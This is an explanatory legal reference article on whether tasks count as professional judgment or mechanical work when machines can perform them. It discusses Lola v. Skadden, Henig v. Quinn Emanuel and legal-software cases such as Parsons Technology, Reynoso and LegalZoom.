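# Defining human professional judgment by what machines cannot do

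## Why the law separates judgment from mechanical work

Professional judgment is the use of discretion in applying specialist knowledge to a particular case, and the professional is personally responsible for it. A doctor exercises it in choosing drugs for a frail patient with four illnesses, and a lawyer in telling a client whether to settle. But much of what doctors and lawyers do is mechanical work, such as copying, sorting, looking things up and filling in forms, and the law often treats this work differently. The difference can decide whether a worker gets overtime pay, whether a company selling legal documents has committed a crime, whether an inventor gets a patent, or who pays when a diagnosis is wrong.

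Courts and regulators have sometimes distinguished judgment from mechanical work by reference to machines. In *Lola v. Skadden* (2015), a US appeals court reasoned that a lawyer doing only what a machine could do was not practising law. Under such a rule, the same work could stop counting as legal practice because machines have improved. Other rules depend on whether a machine actually did the work or whether a person checked it, so the result doesn't change merely because machines become more capable.

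### What a licence does

Each US state reserves law practice for licensed lawyers, with some exceptions, and anyone else who does this work commits the unauthorized practice of law. *Is Your Artificial Intelligence Guilty of the Unauthorized Practice of Law?* (Spahn, 2018) lists injunctions, contempt and criminal conviction among the possible sanctions. In a 2009 Ohio case, a court imposed over $6 million in penalties on two companies that sold living-trust packages through laypeople loosely associated with licensed lawyers.

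The definition of law practice is remarkably vague for an offence with penalties like these. Most states include appearing in court, preparing pleadings, drafting documents that define people's rights, and giving legal advice, but they differ on what else counts. In September 2002 a task force of the American Bar Association (ABA), the main national lawyers' body, proposed to define law practice as applying "legal principles and judgment" to a person's circumstances or objectives when doing so requires legal training. The ABA abandoned the attempt in March 2003, and the task force advised the states to use common sense.

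Spahn reproduces a more concrete rule from Florida, which limits people without a licence to mechanical work on legal forms that the state's supreme court has not approved. They may type up such a form for someone who is representing themselves, but they must copy exactly what the customer has written, with no addition, deletion, correction or comment, and may not discuss the form with the customer. Advising on remedies, or drafting a document for that particular customer, is unlicensed practice.

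Professionals also have duties that come with their reserved tasks. The ABA's model rules of conduct, which most states have adopted in some form, require a lawyer to be competent and to keep client information confidential. The official reason for reserving tasks and imposing duties is to protect the public from unqualified practitioners. *Fighting the Enemy Within?*, an essay on professionalism in care and welfare, also describes a bargain in which an occupation gains a large degree of autonomy if it can establish both special knowledge and an ideal of service. For example, presumably only doctors can judge whether other doctors are competent, and outsiders trust them to do it with patients in mind.

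Finally, a licence gives the client somebody to complain about or sue. The licensed person's responsibility can extend to supervising nonlawyers, as in *In re Garas*, one of Spahn's cases. A lawyer and a nonlawyer set up a company to handle sales of foreclosed homes for the US housing department, whose contract required an admitted attorney among the key personnel. Nonlawyer employees prepared the deeds. The lawyer took no part in daily operations and had no authority over the nonlawyer partner. Although the lawyer reviewed the deeds and title searches, the court found professional misconduct, partly because the lawyer had failed to oversee the company's activities and employees.

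An AI system has no professional licence that can be taken away. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that many professional statutes place their duties on a registered natural person and allow a firm to deliver the regulated service only through that person, so a system that drafts or advises falls outside the scheme. One remedy would be to tie the system to a registered individual who answers for it, and to extend the profession's insurance and disciplinary rules to its work. The same paper adds that where the law measures a duty by what a competent professional would do, that individual must use a tool that outperforms people at reasonable cost, and still answers for the outcome.

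### Why professions describe their work as judgment

In 1970 the sociologists Jamous and Peloille, writing about reforms of the French university hospitals, proposed that professional work has two ingredients. "Technicality" is the part that people can write down as rules, break into steps and delegate. "Indetermination" is the part that escapes rules, and that others credit to the practitioner's own experience and gifts. Professions are distinguished by a high ratio of indetermination to technicality. The ratio places work along a scale, though nobody calculates it as a number. *Knowledge Claims, Jurisdictional Control and Professional Status* (Kroezen, van Dijk and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the two ends with prescribing. A prescription that follows a guideline is technical, while choosing medicines for a frail old person with several diseases is largely indeterminate.

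Traynor, Boland and Buus (2010) explain in *Autonomy, evidence and intuition* that a profession is vulnerable at both ends of the scale. If doctors describe their work as following open rules, managers or rival occupations can learn the rules and take over. If they describe it as private insight, rivals can claim equal or better insight, and too much mystery fails to convince the public. So professions usually claim to combine the two, with judgment making the final decision. The 26 nurses in the study's three London focus groups gave roughly this account, which outsiders find hard to challenge. They spoke of both guidelines and instinct, toned down the instinct (one called it clinical expertise put together quickly), and made their own experience the final arbiter.

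Critics of Jamous and Peloille argued in 1977 that it was unclear whether their ratio measured actual work or professional rhetoric. Any court has the same reason for doubt when members of a profession testify that a task takes judgment.

Such rhetoric has a purpose in the theory that the American sociologist Andrew Abbott sets out in *The System of Professions* (1988). Occupations compete for "jurisdiction", meaning control over a kind of work, and they do so mainly through abstract knowledge. A licence alone does not make a profession, since beauticians have licences too. In a passage quoted in *The professions as an object of study* (2008), Abbott argues that only an abstract body of knowledge lets an occupation redefine its tasks, "defend them from interlopers", and claim new ones, as medicine did with alcoholism and obesity. Routine work is harder to defend, because once a task looks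 routine, it can pass to people without professional standing.

Dutch doctors redrew the line between judgment and mechanical work during the debate over nurse prescribing. Kroezen and colleagues interviewed representatives of 13 organisations and read 34 documents from the debate. The doctors' associations first held that only doctors should prescribe because prescribing took broad medical knowledge, including knowledge of how drugs interact in patients who take many of them. Nurses replied that they were already prescribing, illegally, and were good at it. As reform came to look inevitable, the doctors accepted that nurses could prescribe in "routine" cases, from measured values, under protocols that doctors would help to write. They relabelled the part of the task they gave up as mechanical, so the part they kept still counted as judgment.

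*Professionalisms*, an article in the *Arizona Law Review*, comes close to treating judgment as only a word for whatever a profession wants to keep. It describes a "professional mystique", a belief in a profession's knowledge that the actual knowledge does not justify. A profession needs this mystique more when its knowledge is weaker, and talking obscurely is one way to maintain it. Champy (2018), in *What Are the Issues of Focusing on Irreducible Uncertainties in Professional Work?*, draws the opposite conclusion from similar history. American medicine won its first legal protections when medical science was in its infancy and doctors were well aware of its limits. Champy argues that the protections made sense because the work was so uncertain. When a case is singular and complex, standard solutions can do damage, and somebody has to weigh competing aims, such as a longer life against a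 more comfortable one, and take a risk.

Champy is right that even thorough guidance leaves room for discretion. *Bin it or pin it?*, an article on ethical guidance for doctors during the COVID-19 pandemic, cites the British regulator's rules on consent, under which the amount of information a doctor shares depends on the patient's circumstances. Someone has to decide how much each patient needs. But this does not show that a human must make that decision, and Kroezen and colleagues deliberately did not check whether either side's claims about prescribing were true.

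The law also tends to lag behind changes in how work is done. In Abbott's scheme, as Champy summarises it, occupations settle who does what in the workplace, in public opinion and in law. In the workplace, the more effective arrangement takes two or three years to prevail. Public images of a profession last ten to twenty years, and a boundary written into law is even harder for a rival occupation to cross. A statute may therefore protect a task as judgment even though offices have treated it as routine for years.

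### Four kinds of test

What a machine can do seems like a neutral test of professional judgment, since a machine has no professional status to defend. Legal rules use this test, or decline to use it, in four main ways. The labels in the table are this reference's own, not established legal terms, and the examples are invented.

| Test | What decides the matter | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability test | Whether a machine could do the task, whoever in fact did it | A surveyor may charge the professional rate only for work that no software could do. |
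| Origin test | Whether a human mind in fact produced the result | A design prize is open only to buildings that a person thought up. |
| Status test | Whether the person in the role is a natural person or holds a licence, however well a machine performs | Only a registered pharmacist may release a prescription. |
| Review test | Whether a person checked, or could have checked, the machine's output | A bank may refuse a loan by computer only if an officer has read the file. |

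The tests can disagree about the same piece of work. Suppose a registered engineer calculates the load on a footbridge by hand, although ordinary software could do it. This is mechanical work under a capability test but human work under an origin test, and the engineer's registration satisfies a status test. A review test doesn't apply, because there is no machine output to review. Now suppose the software does the calculation and the engineer signs it unread. The work is still mechanical under the capability test. It now fails the origin test, but still passes a status test that requires only a registered engineer's signature. Whether it passes the review test depends on whether that test requires the engineer to check the figures or only to have the opportunity to do so.

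### The arithmetic of a capability test

A little set notation shows why capability tests behave oddly over time. Let T be the set of all tasks in a field, and M(t) the set of tasks that machines can do at time t. The work that a capability test leaves to professionals is

R(t) = T − M(t),

that is, every task in T that is not also in M(t). Suppose that T stays fixed and that machines never lose an ability, so that everything in M at an earlier date is still in M at a later one. Then any task still reserved at the later date was already reserved at the earlier date: if machines cannot do it now, they could not do it then. No task ever enters R. The reserved work can stay the same for a while, but the only direction in which it can move is down.

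*Losing our judgment?* (Westwood, 2016), an article for Scottish solicitors, divides the exercise of professional judgment into eleven steps, from gathering the facts to carrying out the client's choice. The table below uses a similar but simpler list of ten tasks for a solicitor who advises a shopkeeper on a lease. The machine abilities it gives for two dates are invented.

| Task | First date | Second date |
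|---|---|---|
| 1. Put the client's papers in order | Machine | Machine |
| 2. Find the clauses on rent and repairs | Machine | Machine |
| 3. Compare the lease with a standard form | Machine | Machine |
| 4. Find the relevant statutes and cases | Reserved | Machine |
| 5. Summarise the lease in plain words | Reserved | Machine |
| 6. Draft amendments | Reserved | Machine |
| 7. Predict how a court would read a disputed clause | Reserved | Machine |
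| 8. Find out what the shopkeeper really wants | Reserved | Reserved |
| 9. Recommend whether to sign | Reserved | Reserved |
| 10. Negotiate with the landlord | Reserved | Reserved |

Between the first date and the second, M grows from three tasks to seven and R shrinks from seven to three. A solicitor who does task 6 by hand on both dates, in the same way and equally well, is practising a profession on the first and doing mechanical work on the second. This is so even if nobody has bought the software, because the test depends on what a machine could do. If the solicitor's duties attach only to reserved work, they no longer apply to task 6 on the second date. The shopkeeper with a badly drafted amendment would then have to rely on other law, such as contract or negligence.

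The number of tasks is a poor measure of hours or fees, since Task 10 might take longer than the other nine together. The result also depends on who writes the list. If the writer splits "draft amendments" into "produce the wording" and "decide which risks the client should bear", part of the lost task returns to R. Abbott describes this kind of redefinition, and the Dutch doctors did much the same with prescribing. T can grow too, for example when checking a machine's draft becomes a separate task. The result also depends on what "can" means. A machine that drafts a passable amendment nine times out of ten is inside M on a loose standard and outside it on a strict one, and a court cannot tell from the notation which standard to apply.

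Westwood wrote just after a program had matched the judges' decisions in 31 of 32 American appeal cases. Westwood held that software could partly complete only some of the eleven steps, and warned that lawyers who let it take over their core work risked being replicated themselves.

Computer scientists have a saying about intelligence with the same structure. In the *CV* on his website, Larry Tesler writes that he said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet" in about 1970, and that he is usually misquoted as saying "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet." He was describing people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, and who therefore can't call anything a machine or an animal does intelligence. Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) helped to spread the remark, and a blog post about language models uses another variant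 as its title, *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* (2024).

The change from "haven't done" to "cannot do" would matter in court. Machines can do everything they have already done, and perhaps much more, so a rule based on Tesler's "haven't done" would reserve at least as much work as one based on "cannot do". It would also be easier to apply, because a litigant can prove that a machine has done a task by producing an example. Proving that a machine could do a task nobody has given it requires a prediction, usually from an expert.

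## Document review and the practice of law: Lola v. Skadden

*Lola v. Skadden*, a suit over unpaid overtime, is the case in which a US appeals court came closest to adopting a capability test. One of the judges raised the subject of machines at the hearing. The written arguments had not discussed it, and no expert gave evidence on it.

David Lola held a California law licence and lived in North Carolina. From April 2012 he spent fifteen months there reviewing documents for Skadden, Arps, Slate, Meagher & Flom, a large New York law firm, through the agency Tower Legal Staffing. The documents related to a group of lawsuits in federal court in Ohio. In US civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial. Someone must go through the files, sometimes millions of them, and decide which to hand over and which to withhold, for example because they contain confidential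 legal advice. Large firms often hire temporary lawyers for this.

According to the complaint, Lola looked for listed search terms in each document, assigned the document to a category the defendants had already chosen, and sometimes drew black boxes over passages according to set protocols. He alleged that this was his entire job. *Lola v. Skadden and the Automation of the Legal Profession* (Simon, Lindsay and colleagues, 2018) notes that, according to the complaint, software had marked most of the documents before Lola saw them. He worked roughly 45 to 55 hours a week, and Tower paid him the same $25 for every hour.

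### Why a licence did not settle the claim

The federal Fair Labor Standards Act generally requires employers to pay one and a half times the regular rate for hours beyond forty a week. It exempts people who work in a "professional capacity". Under the Labor Department's rules at the time, most professionals were exempt only if they earned a salary or fee of at least $455 a week and their main duty required advanced knowledge. The department distinguishes such work, which requires consistent discretion and judgment, from "routine mental, manual, mechanical or physical work".

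Lawyers and doctors have a separate rule, with no minimum salary and no inquiry into their main duty. They are exempt if they hold a valid licence and are "actually engaged" in practice. Lola had a licence, but the second requirement depends on the work itself, so he could still win if sorting documents was not practising law.

Two courts ruled on that point. In *Lola v. Skadden, Arps, Slate, Meagher & Flom LLP*, Judge Sullivan (2014) dismissed the claim at trial level in New York. In *Lola v. Skadden, Arps, Slate, Meagher & Flom*, Judge Pooler (2015) revived it for a three-judge panel of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York.

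The two courts agreed on most issues. Lola wanted a new federal definition of law practice, but both courts refused because the states, not the federal government, license and discipline lawyers. They then had to choose among the laws of four states: North Carolina, where Lola worked; California, which had licensed him; Ohio, where the lawsuits were pending; and New York, where Skadden had its offices. Both chose North Carolina's because that state had the greatest interest. Sullivan also wanted employers to be able to work out in advance whether they owed overtime, which is easier when the law depends on where staff work, since employers usually know that.

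### Two readings of an ethics opinion

North Carolina's statute defines practising law as "performing any legal service" for someone else, which is little help in deciding what counts as a legal service, so both courts turned to a state bar ethics opinion, numbered for 2007 but issued in April 2008. A lawyer had asked about sending work abroad to people without a US law licence, and the bar's ethics committee allowed it under supervision. The committee classed accounting, document assembly and clerical work as administrative support, and document review, legal research and contract drafting as "limited legal support services". It said the foreign assistants could not exercise independent legal judgment in making decisions for a client, and it reminded lawyers not to help anyone practise without a licence.

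Sullivan concluded that document review is the practice of law no matter who does it. On this reading, a lawyer's supervision makes it lawful for a nonlawyer to do the work but doesn't change what the work is. Sullivan also thought it didn't matter that Lola's work took no judgment. He pointed out that drafting a brief is plainly legal work, even though it includes checking quotations, fixing typing errors and putting citations into the required style.

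Pooler drew the opposite conclusion from the same document. The committee had not said which kinds of document review were law practice, but it had barred the assistants from using independent legal judgment. Pooler wrote that this "strongly suggests" that practising law in North Carolina involves "at least a modicum of independent legal judgment". Two North Carolina trial court decisions had relied partly on legal judgment in cases about unlicensed practice, and courts in Nevada, Colorado, Oregon, Illinois and New York had used similar ideas.

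Sullivan explains the committee's warning better. If supervised review were not legal work, it is hard to see why a lawyer who left it unsupervised would risk helping someone to practise without a licence. But the example of the brief proves less than Sullivan needed. A junior lawyer who checks citations usually also does work that requires judgment, while Lola alleged that his job consisted only of the dull parts. The committee was answering a question about outsourcing, and neither reading follows from its words with certainty.

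Pooler seems to have been aware of this. In a footnote, the court said it might have sent the question to North Carolina's own courts, but the state had no procedure for answering questions from federal judges.

### The machine point at oral argument

The passage about machines comes at the end of the appeals court's opinion. Lola's central allegation was that he worked under such tight constraints that he used no legal judgment. Pooler wrote that the complaint, read in his favour, alleged that he "provided services that a machine could have provided". She then noted the parties' agreement that someone reviewing documents who undertakes tasks that "could otherwise be performed entirely by a machine" is not engaged in the practice of law.

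Simon and colleagues listened to the recording of the 29 May 2015 hearing and traced the idea to Judge Raymond Lohier. Neither side had raised it before the trial court or in its appeal briefs. When Lola's lawyer said that no state would regard this work as law practice, Lohier remarked that a machine could do it. The lawyer answered that a machine did do it and that Lola simply oversaw the machine. Lohier then wondered why such perfunctory oversight would need a human.

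Judge Lohier later told Brian Gershengorn, who represented both Skadden and Tower, that a computer could check whether documents contained the search terms, and asked, "how in the world is that the practice of law, under any jurisdiction?" Gershengorn disagreed at first. Pressed again, he accepted that it would not be law practice "if a computer is doing it", but immediately added that those were not the facts. He said a licensed lawyer had done this review and had needed to know what he was redacting.

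Gershengorn's concession, at least in the part that Simon and colleagues transcribe, was about work that a computer is doing, but the sentence in the opinion is about work that a computer could do, even if a person does it. A law firm could easily accept the first statement and reject the second, because only the second covers work done by a person like Lola.

The origin of the sentence also limits its authority. Courts usually rely on opposing lawyers to expose the weaknesses of a proposed rule, but here neither side had prepared an argument about machines. The judges took the point as agreed, so they didn't have to decide it. They might have decided the same way after full argument, but they gave no reasons to cite.

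The case was also at its earliest stage, a motion to dismiss, when a court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would support a claim. The appeals court therefore held only that document review is not automatically law practice, and sent the case back. It did not find that Lola's work was mechanical or that any machine could have done it. The *Harvard Law Review* likewise stated in the subtitle of its comment, *Lola v. Skadden, Arps, Slate, Meagher & Flom LLP*, that document review "is not per se" law practice under the wage statute. As Simon and colleagues point out, the trial judge could still have ruled against Lola after hearing the evidence.

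Lawyers cite the decision as 620 F. App'x 37, referring to the Federal Appendix, a series that collected appeals court decisions not selected for the main reports. Such decisions generally don't bind later courts, though lawyers may cite them as persuasive authority. The placement is slightly odd, since the opinion is signed and lacks the "summary order" heading that the Second Circuit normally puts on its nonbinding rulings. Even a binding opinion would have left North Carolina's courts free to disagree, because federal courts don't have the final say on state law.

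### What the claim was worth

Lola had already received his ordinary $25 for each overtime hour, but not the extra half, or $12.50. He was owed this for five hours a week if he worked 45 hours, and for fifteen if he worked 55. The table is based on the assumption that he worked the same hours every week for fifteen months, or about 65 weeks.

| Hours a week | Unpaid premium a week | Over 65 weeks | With a further one-third |
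|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 45 | $62.50 | $4,062.50 | $5,417 |
| 50 | $125.00 | $8,125.00 | $10,833 |
| 55 | $187.50 | $12,187.50 | $16,250 |

The last column reflects the settlement. Lola and two other reviewers settled for $75,000 in total, and the staffing agency paid all of it. The ABA Journal's *Skadden, staffing agency OK payment of $75K to doc-review lawyer trio* reports that the plaintiffs received all of their compensatory damages and one-third of the liquidated damages they might have won at trial. Liquidated damages are an additional sum that workers can claim under the wage statute, and they can equal the unpaid wages.

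An equal split would be $25,000 each, well above the highest figure in the table. But the money also had to cover the plaintiffs' lawyers, according to the National Law Review. Simon and colleagues cite an estimate that Lola received about $7,500 and a small bonus for leading the case, with similar amounts for the other two. A payment of $7,500 would fit a working week of about 47 hours. Payments of that size would leave around $50,000 for the lawyers, more than twice the three clients' combined share.

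The legal question was worth much more to the industry than to Lola. A hundred reviewers on his pay, working 50 hours a week for a year, would be owed $650,000 in unpaid overtime premiums, before any additional damages. Simon and colleagues report that Lola could not get another document review job afterward, believed that the industry had blackballed him, and at one point lived in his car.

According to Farrell Fritz's *In Parallel Case to Lola v. Skadden Arps* (2016), Judge Sullivan, who had dismissed the claim the year before, approved the settlement on 22 December 2015. The settlement allowed the plaintiffs to tell reporters little beyond "no comment". No court determined how much judgment Lola's work had required or what the software on the project could do.

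### The same work with a full record

Eight days later, another judge in the same New York courthouse decided a very similar claim, *Henig v. Quinn Emanuel Urquhart & Sullivan, LLP*. William Henig, a New York lawyer represented by the same lawyer as Lola, had reviewed documents for the law firm Quinn Emanuel for two months in 2012 at a flat $35 an hour. But Henig's case had gone through discovery, so Judge Abrams (2015) could look at training slides, testimony and a count of every tag Henig had applied.

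Henig had reviewed 12,938 documents in 297 hours, about one every 83 seconds. He marked 10,103 of them "responsive", meaning they fell within the other side's requests, and 1,845 privileged, meaning the client could withhold all or part of them. Quinn Emanuel warned in its slides that privilege "can be tricky" and involved many grey areas. Henig said the firm's spoken instructions had removed the difficulty, because a document counted as responsive if it contained a name or term on a list, and as privileged if it had passed between a lawyer and a client.

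Abrams assumed that Henig had received these instructions but still ruled against him, because his tagging showed that he had gone beyond them. Henig applied a privilege that protects government deliberations to one document because of the body that had produced it, and testified that he "took a wing" in doing so. He marked another as "key" because an angry senior person seemed to have sent it and it "didn't seem like something that should be buried". His comments about possible privilege on three documents did not depend on spotting a lawyer's name. Nobody checked most of the 2,835 documents he marked as nonresponsive, so his decision to withhold those was final.

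The last of these facts is the most persuasive. A reviewer whose mistakes nobody will catch has real responsibility to the client, even if the work is dull. The "key" document is weaker evidence, partly because noticing that an executive is furious doesn't take a law degree. Abrams reasoned that because Henig tagged only one document as key, he must have been exercising judgment throughout. But the slides suggested that reviewers would tag about 1% of documents as key, which would have been roughly 129 of Henig's. His single use of the tag fits his claim that nobody had told him to use it.

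Employment Law Worldview's *After Further Review, No Overtime for New York Contract Attorneys* attributes the different outcomes in Lola and Henig partly to the different state laws. The state laws probably mattered less than the evidence. Both sides in Henig accepted that the case depended on legal judgment, which was also the standard Pooler applied for North Carolina, citing New York's highest court in support. The article explains the outcomes better when it notes that Lola alleged his work was entirely mechanical, while Henig said his was mostly mechanical.

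The machine sentence played a small part in the decision. Abrams took it to mean that lawyers exercise no legal judgment when they provide services that a machine could provide. But Henig's lawyer admitted that his client had not claimed to do machine work. Henig claimed instead that his tasks needed "a modicum of human judgment, but no legal judgment". Abrams therefore decided the case on the work Henig had done, without needing to consider what machines could do.

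Abrams's ruling seems to be the only later court decision to discuss the sentence, though a full search of the legal databases might find others. Most of the interest has come from outside the courts. The Tennessee Bar Association, for example, stressed *Lola*'s importance in a 2018 report on AI and legal ethics, as Simon and colleagues note.

### Which machine, and when?

A task that software can do may still require judgment when a lawyer does it. It was natural to assume otherwise in 2015, because searching for listed words was something computers did well and lawyers did without thinking. Above the Law, a legal news site, raised this objection soon after the ruling. It quoted the software company Kira Systems, which said its product helped lawyers find and analyse complicated contract clauses more accurately than similar lawyers working without it. The company had an obvious interest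 in saying so, but the objection doesn't depend on its product. Language models now draft and summarise legal documents too, so a court that applied the sentence literally would exclude far more than document sorting from the practice of law.

To use the sentence as a rule, a court would first have to choose a machine, which might be the software on the reviewer's own screen, the best product on the market, or a prototype that no law firm can buy. The choice probably would not have changed the result in Lola's case, because word search is so basic, but it could decide a case about a lawyer who judges whether a letter is privileged.

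The court would also need a standard of accuracy. "Entirely" may mean without human help, without mistakes, or both. If software had reviewed Henig's 12,938 documents and made the right choice 95% of the time, it would have got about 647 wrong. At 99%, it would still have got about 129 wrong, and one of those might have been a confidential letter that went to the other side. People make mistakes too, so perfection can't be the standard. Comparing the software with ordinary reviewers would be more sensible, but someone would have to measure the accuracy of both and decide how to weigh harmless errors against the disclosure of a confidential document.

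Supervision adds to the problem. Simon and colleagues infer from the hearing that a task counts as practising law if a machine does it but a lawyer must oversee the result. Lola's own lawyer had described the job as overseeing a machine. On that reading, Lola was practising law and should have lost, unless the oversight was too trivial to count, as Judge Lohier suggested. He may be right, but his answer brings back the question of how much judgment the person used, which the comparison with machines was supposed to make unnecessary.

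The court would also have to choose the date at which to judge what machines can do. Lola did the work in 2012 and 2013, and the appeals court ruled in 2015. Overtime depends on each week's hours, so the date of the work is the only fair choice. Otherwise, employers could owe overtime for past weeks because of software released later. But employers would then have to know every week what machines can do. Sullivan had chosen the law of the place of work partly so that employers could predict what they owed, and few payroll departments could predict the state of document software.

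These problems are much smaller if a machine's ability to do the work is only evidence that the work takes no judgment. The rule is then Pooler's requirement of a modicum of judgment, and if a simple word search could do the same work, that is a good reason to think Lola used none. The inference is weaker for more capable software, which may be imitating judgment that the reviewer does exercise. The opinion is also better read as treating the machine as evidence, because its remark about machines comes after its conclusion that Lola had adequately alleged a lack of judgment.

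### Whether the work also leaves professional regulation

Simon and colleagues read the decision much more broadly. They argue that the court "effectively granted the makers of such machines" the power to take tasks out of law practice by automating them entirely. The rules for lawyers might then no longer govern those tasks, and a company could sell them to the public without a licence. Kira Systems' *Implications of Lola v Skadden for document reviewers and their computer replacements* (2015) had already suggested that machines might be incapable of unauthorized practice of law.

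Simon and colleagues see advantages in this, since companies could offer new services without the profession's restrictions. But they warn that without lawyers who have the knowledge and the duty to test a program's answers, clients might discover an error only after relying on it. They doubt that the judges had considered any of this, and given how the point arose, it seems likely that the judges had not.

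Although *Lola* was a wage case, the appeals court declined to write a special definition of the practice of law for overtime. It used North Carolina's general definition, read it together with the statute on unauthorized practice, and relied on cases about unlicensed legal services. If that definition excludes whatever a machine can do, the exclusion should apply to licensing as well.

When the same definition of law practice governs both overtime and who may provide legal services, a broad definition protects clients from unqualified providers but denies overtime to temporary lawyers who do tedious work for $25 an hour. A judge who sympathises with a document reviewer and narrows the definition to allow overtime may unintentionally loosen the rules for software companies, leaving clients with less protection. A separate federal meaning for "actually engaged" in practice, which is roughly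 what Lola had asked for, would have avoided this conflict.

Still, the ruling is too weak to support the conclusion that Simon and colleagues draw from it. They extend a sentence about an individual reviewing documents for a lawsuit to every legal task. The ruling also rests on a concession, and neither Skadden nor Tower had any reason at the hearing to think about consumers who buy legal help from a program. A state bar pursuing a software company, as North Carolina's was then doing with the online document seller LegalZoom, could answer that it had made no such concession.

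A new label would also not have changed who was responsible for Lola's review. He worked under Skadden's lawyers, and the ethics opinion that both courts relied on made supervision a condition of delegating such work. If he had let a privileged letter through, the client could have complained about the firm whether or not his hours counted as law practice. The danger that Simon and colleagues describe is greater when a customer gets the same service directly from a software company and no lawyer is responsible for it.

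## Software that gives legal help: from form-fillers to Nippon Life v. OpenAI

A company that sells legal help through software usually has no licence to practise law, and often no lawyer reviews what the program gives the customer. Regulators and customers have been suing such companies since the 1990s. Courts have mostly ruled against the companies when the program did more than copy down what the customer typed. Yet the *Lola* court's remark implies that work a machine can do is never law practice, which would mean that no program could ever practise law.

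### Typing for a customer and advising one

Courts and bars first had to decide what human typists could do without a law licence. Under the scrivener's exception, named after professional copyists, someone without a licence may write a customer's information onto a legal form. Choosing the form, suggesting what to put in it or explaining its effect counts as practising law. Florida's version is strict and requires typists to copy the information exactly. New Jersey allows slightly more, as Spahn reports. Nonlawyers there may sell fill-in-the-blank certificates for forming a company and may "type, transcribe, or translate" the customer's answers onto them, but only lawyers may draft the company's bylaws. As an exception, accountants may advise on the certificates if they tell clients that a lawyer's help is advisable.

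Books of instructions were harder to classify, because they give advice, but the same advice to every reader. In the 1960s a court convicted Norman Dacey, who was not a lawyer, of a misdemeanour for publishing *How to Avoid Probate*. A New York appeals court later upheld his right to publish it. A Texas court was stricter in 1969, when it stopped a layperson from selling blank will forms, reasoning that such a form was "almost a will itself".

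Software can do the work of both the typist and the book, but unlike either, it can also use a customer's answers to decide which clause to print. If nobody at the company ever meets the customer, it isn't obvious whether anyone has given advice.

### Quicken Family Lawyer and the Texas legislature

In the late 1990s Parsons Technology sold a program called Quicken Family Lawyer through shops in Texas. It contained over 100 forms, including leases, premarital agreements and seven kinds of will, according to CaseBriefsCo's *Unauthorized Practice Of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology, Inc*. Parsons promised on the packaging that expert attorneys had developed the product and that it would "interview you in a logical order, tailoring documents to your situation". But after installation, customers saw an on-screen notice that the program could not provide specific information for their exact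 situation. The notice wasn't on the box, and customers could see it again only by looking in the help menu.

The state's Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee sued, and in January 1999 federal judge Barefoot Sanders ruled that selling the program was practising law. Texas defined law practice to include giving advice and doing any work that calls for "legal skill or knowledge", and the statute named wills and contracts as examples. The interview made the program more than a set of blank forms, and the judge thought the marketing would mislead buyers into relying on the documents.

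Texas legislators undid the ruling within five months. The House Research Organization's *Exemptions for legal self-help materials from law practice definition* (1999) sets out the debate. Supporters of an exemption argued that banning the software violated free speech, that many legal problems were too simple to justify a lawyer's fee, and that nobody had documented a consumer complaint about self-help materials. Opponents objected to the "cyber lawyer", an on-screen lawyer who asked questions and gave opinions. They added that people harmed by a program cannot turn to the courts or the state bar, as clients of an incompetent attorney can.

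The original bill would have exempted products that clearly indicated that no Texas lawyer had prepared them. Critics asked what the warning should say if a Texas lawyer had contributed, which would have been a problem for a company that advertised its expert attorneys. The Texas Legislature changed the wording, and software is now outside law practice if it "clearly and conspicuously" states that it is not a substitute for an attorney's advice. In June 1999, the Fifth Circuit cancelled the ban because of the new law, in *The Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology Inc*. Parsons could then sell the same program as long as the label was clear enough.

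### A bankruptcy program that chose the exemptions

The most important ruling for chatbots is *In Re Jayson Reynoso*, from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In it, Judge Fletcher (2007) considered a website called the Ziinet Bankruptcy Engine. Reynoso paid its owner, Frankfort Digital Services, $219 for 60 days' access. He typed in his debts, income and property, and the program produced a complete set of bankruptcy forms. It determined where each piece of information went, selected the exemptions that would let him keep certain property, and added the legal citations. Reynoso testified that he had not typed in the section of California law cited on his form.

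The program also inserted a declaration that Reynoso had prepared everything himself, "without any human intervention other than mine", and that nobody had given him legal advice. The declaration left out the $219. A bankruptcy trustee noticed errors in the forms, questioned Reynoso, and learned about the website.

Frankfort argued that it only created and owned software that customers used to prepare their own forms. Fletcher disagreed, because Reynoso had supplied data and printed the result, much as the customer of a human form-preparer does, and the software had turned the data into answers. Frankfort was therefore a "bankruptcy petition preparer", a nonlawyer who may type bankruptcy forms for a fee but must sign them and disclose the payment.

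Applying California law, Fletcher also held that Frankfort had gone well beyond typing and had practised law without a licence, based on several features of the business taken together. Frankfort advertised that its system "knows the law", promised services comparable to those of a top bankruptcy lawyer, and sold guides to supposed loopholes. Its software chose exemptions, which an earlier court had said takes "legal judgment beyond the capacity and knowledge of lay persons". Fletcher called the result "personalized — albeit automated — counsel".

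Fletcher looked at what the customer received and held Frankfort responsible for supplying it, even though a machine had made the choices. But in a final note she declined to decide whether "software alone" would count as practicing law, so a company with a plainer website and no guides to loopholes could argue that its case is different.

The bankruptcy court found Frankfort's service practically worthless and ordered the company to refund a year's fees to every customer in northern California. It also barred Frankfort from preparing petitions there.

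### LegalZoom in Missouri and North Carolina

LegalZoom's business was more respectable than Frankfort's, but its service raised the same problem. Customers answered questions on its website, which used the answers to produce a will or the papers for a new company. Employees, some of them nonlawyers, then checked the answers for gaps, inconsistencies and spelling mistakes, as Quimbee's *Janson v. LegalZoom.com, Inc* describes. Missouri customers sued over the fees they had paid. According to Lexplug's *Janson v. LegalZoom.com, Inc*, the class included everyone in the state who had bought document preparation from LegalZoom since December 2004.

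Missouri let companies sell blank forms and do-it-yourself kits if they gave no personal advice. In 2011 a federal trial court decided that LegalZoom's service was not a kit, because the company prepared the document for the customer. The court reasoned that a computer can do this only if a person has programmed it with Missouri law, so the service differed little from a lawyer asking questions and drafting from the answers. The parties settled soon afterward, before trial.

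Adams Drafting's *LegalZoom and the Slippery Slope of Unauthorized-Practice-of-Law Analysis* calls the court's reasoning unpersuasive, including its distinction between printed and online forms. The distinction is thin. A customer with young children ends up with the same will whether they copy out clause B as a printed kit instructs or tick a box on a website that inserts it for them. The kit's reader can also see the clauses that don't apply and notice a mistake, but that is a small difference on which to base an offence.

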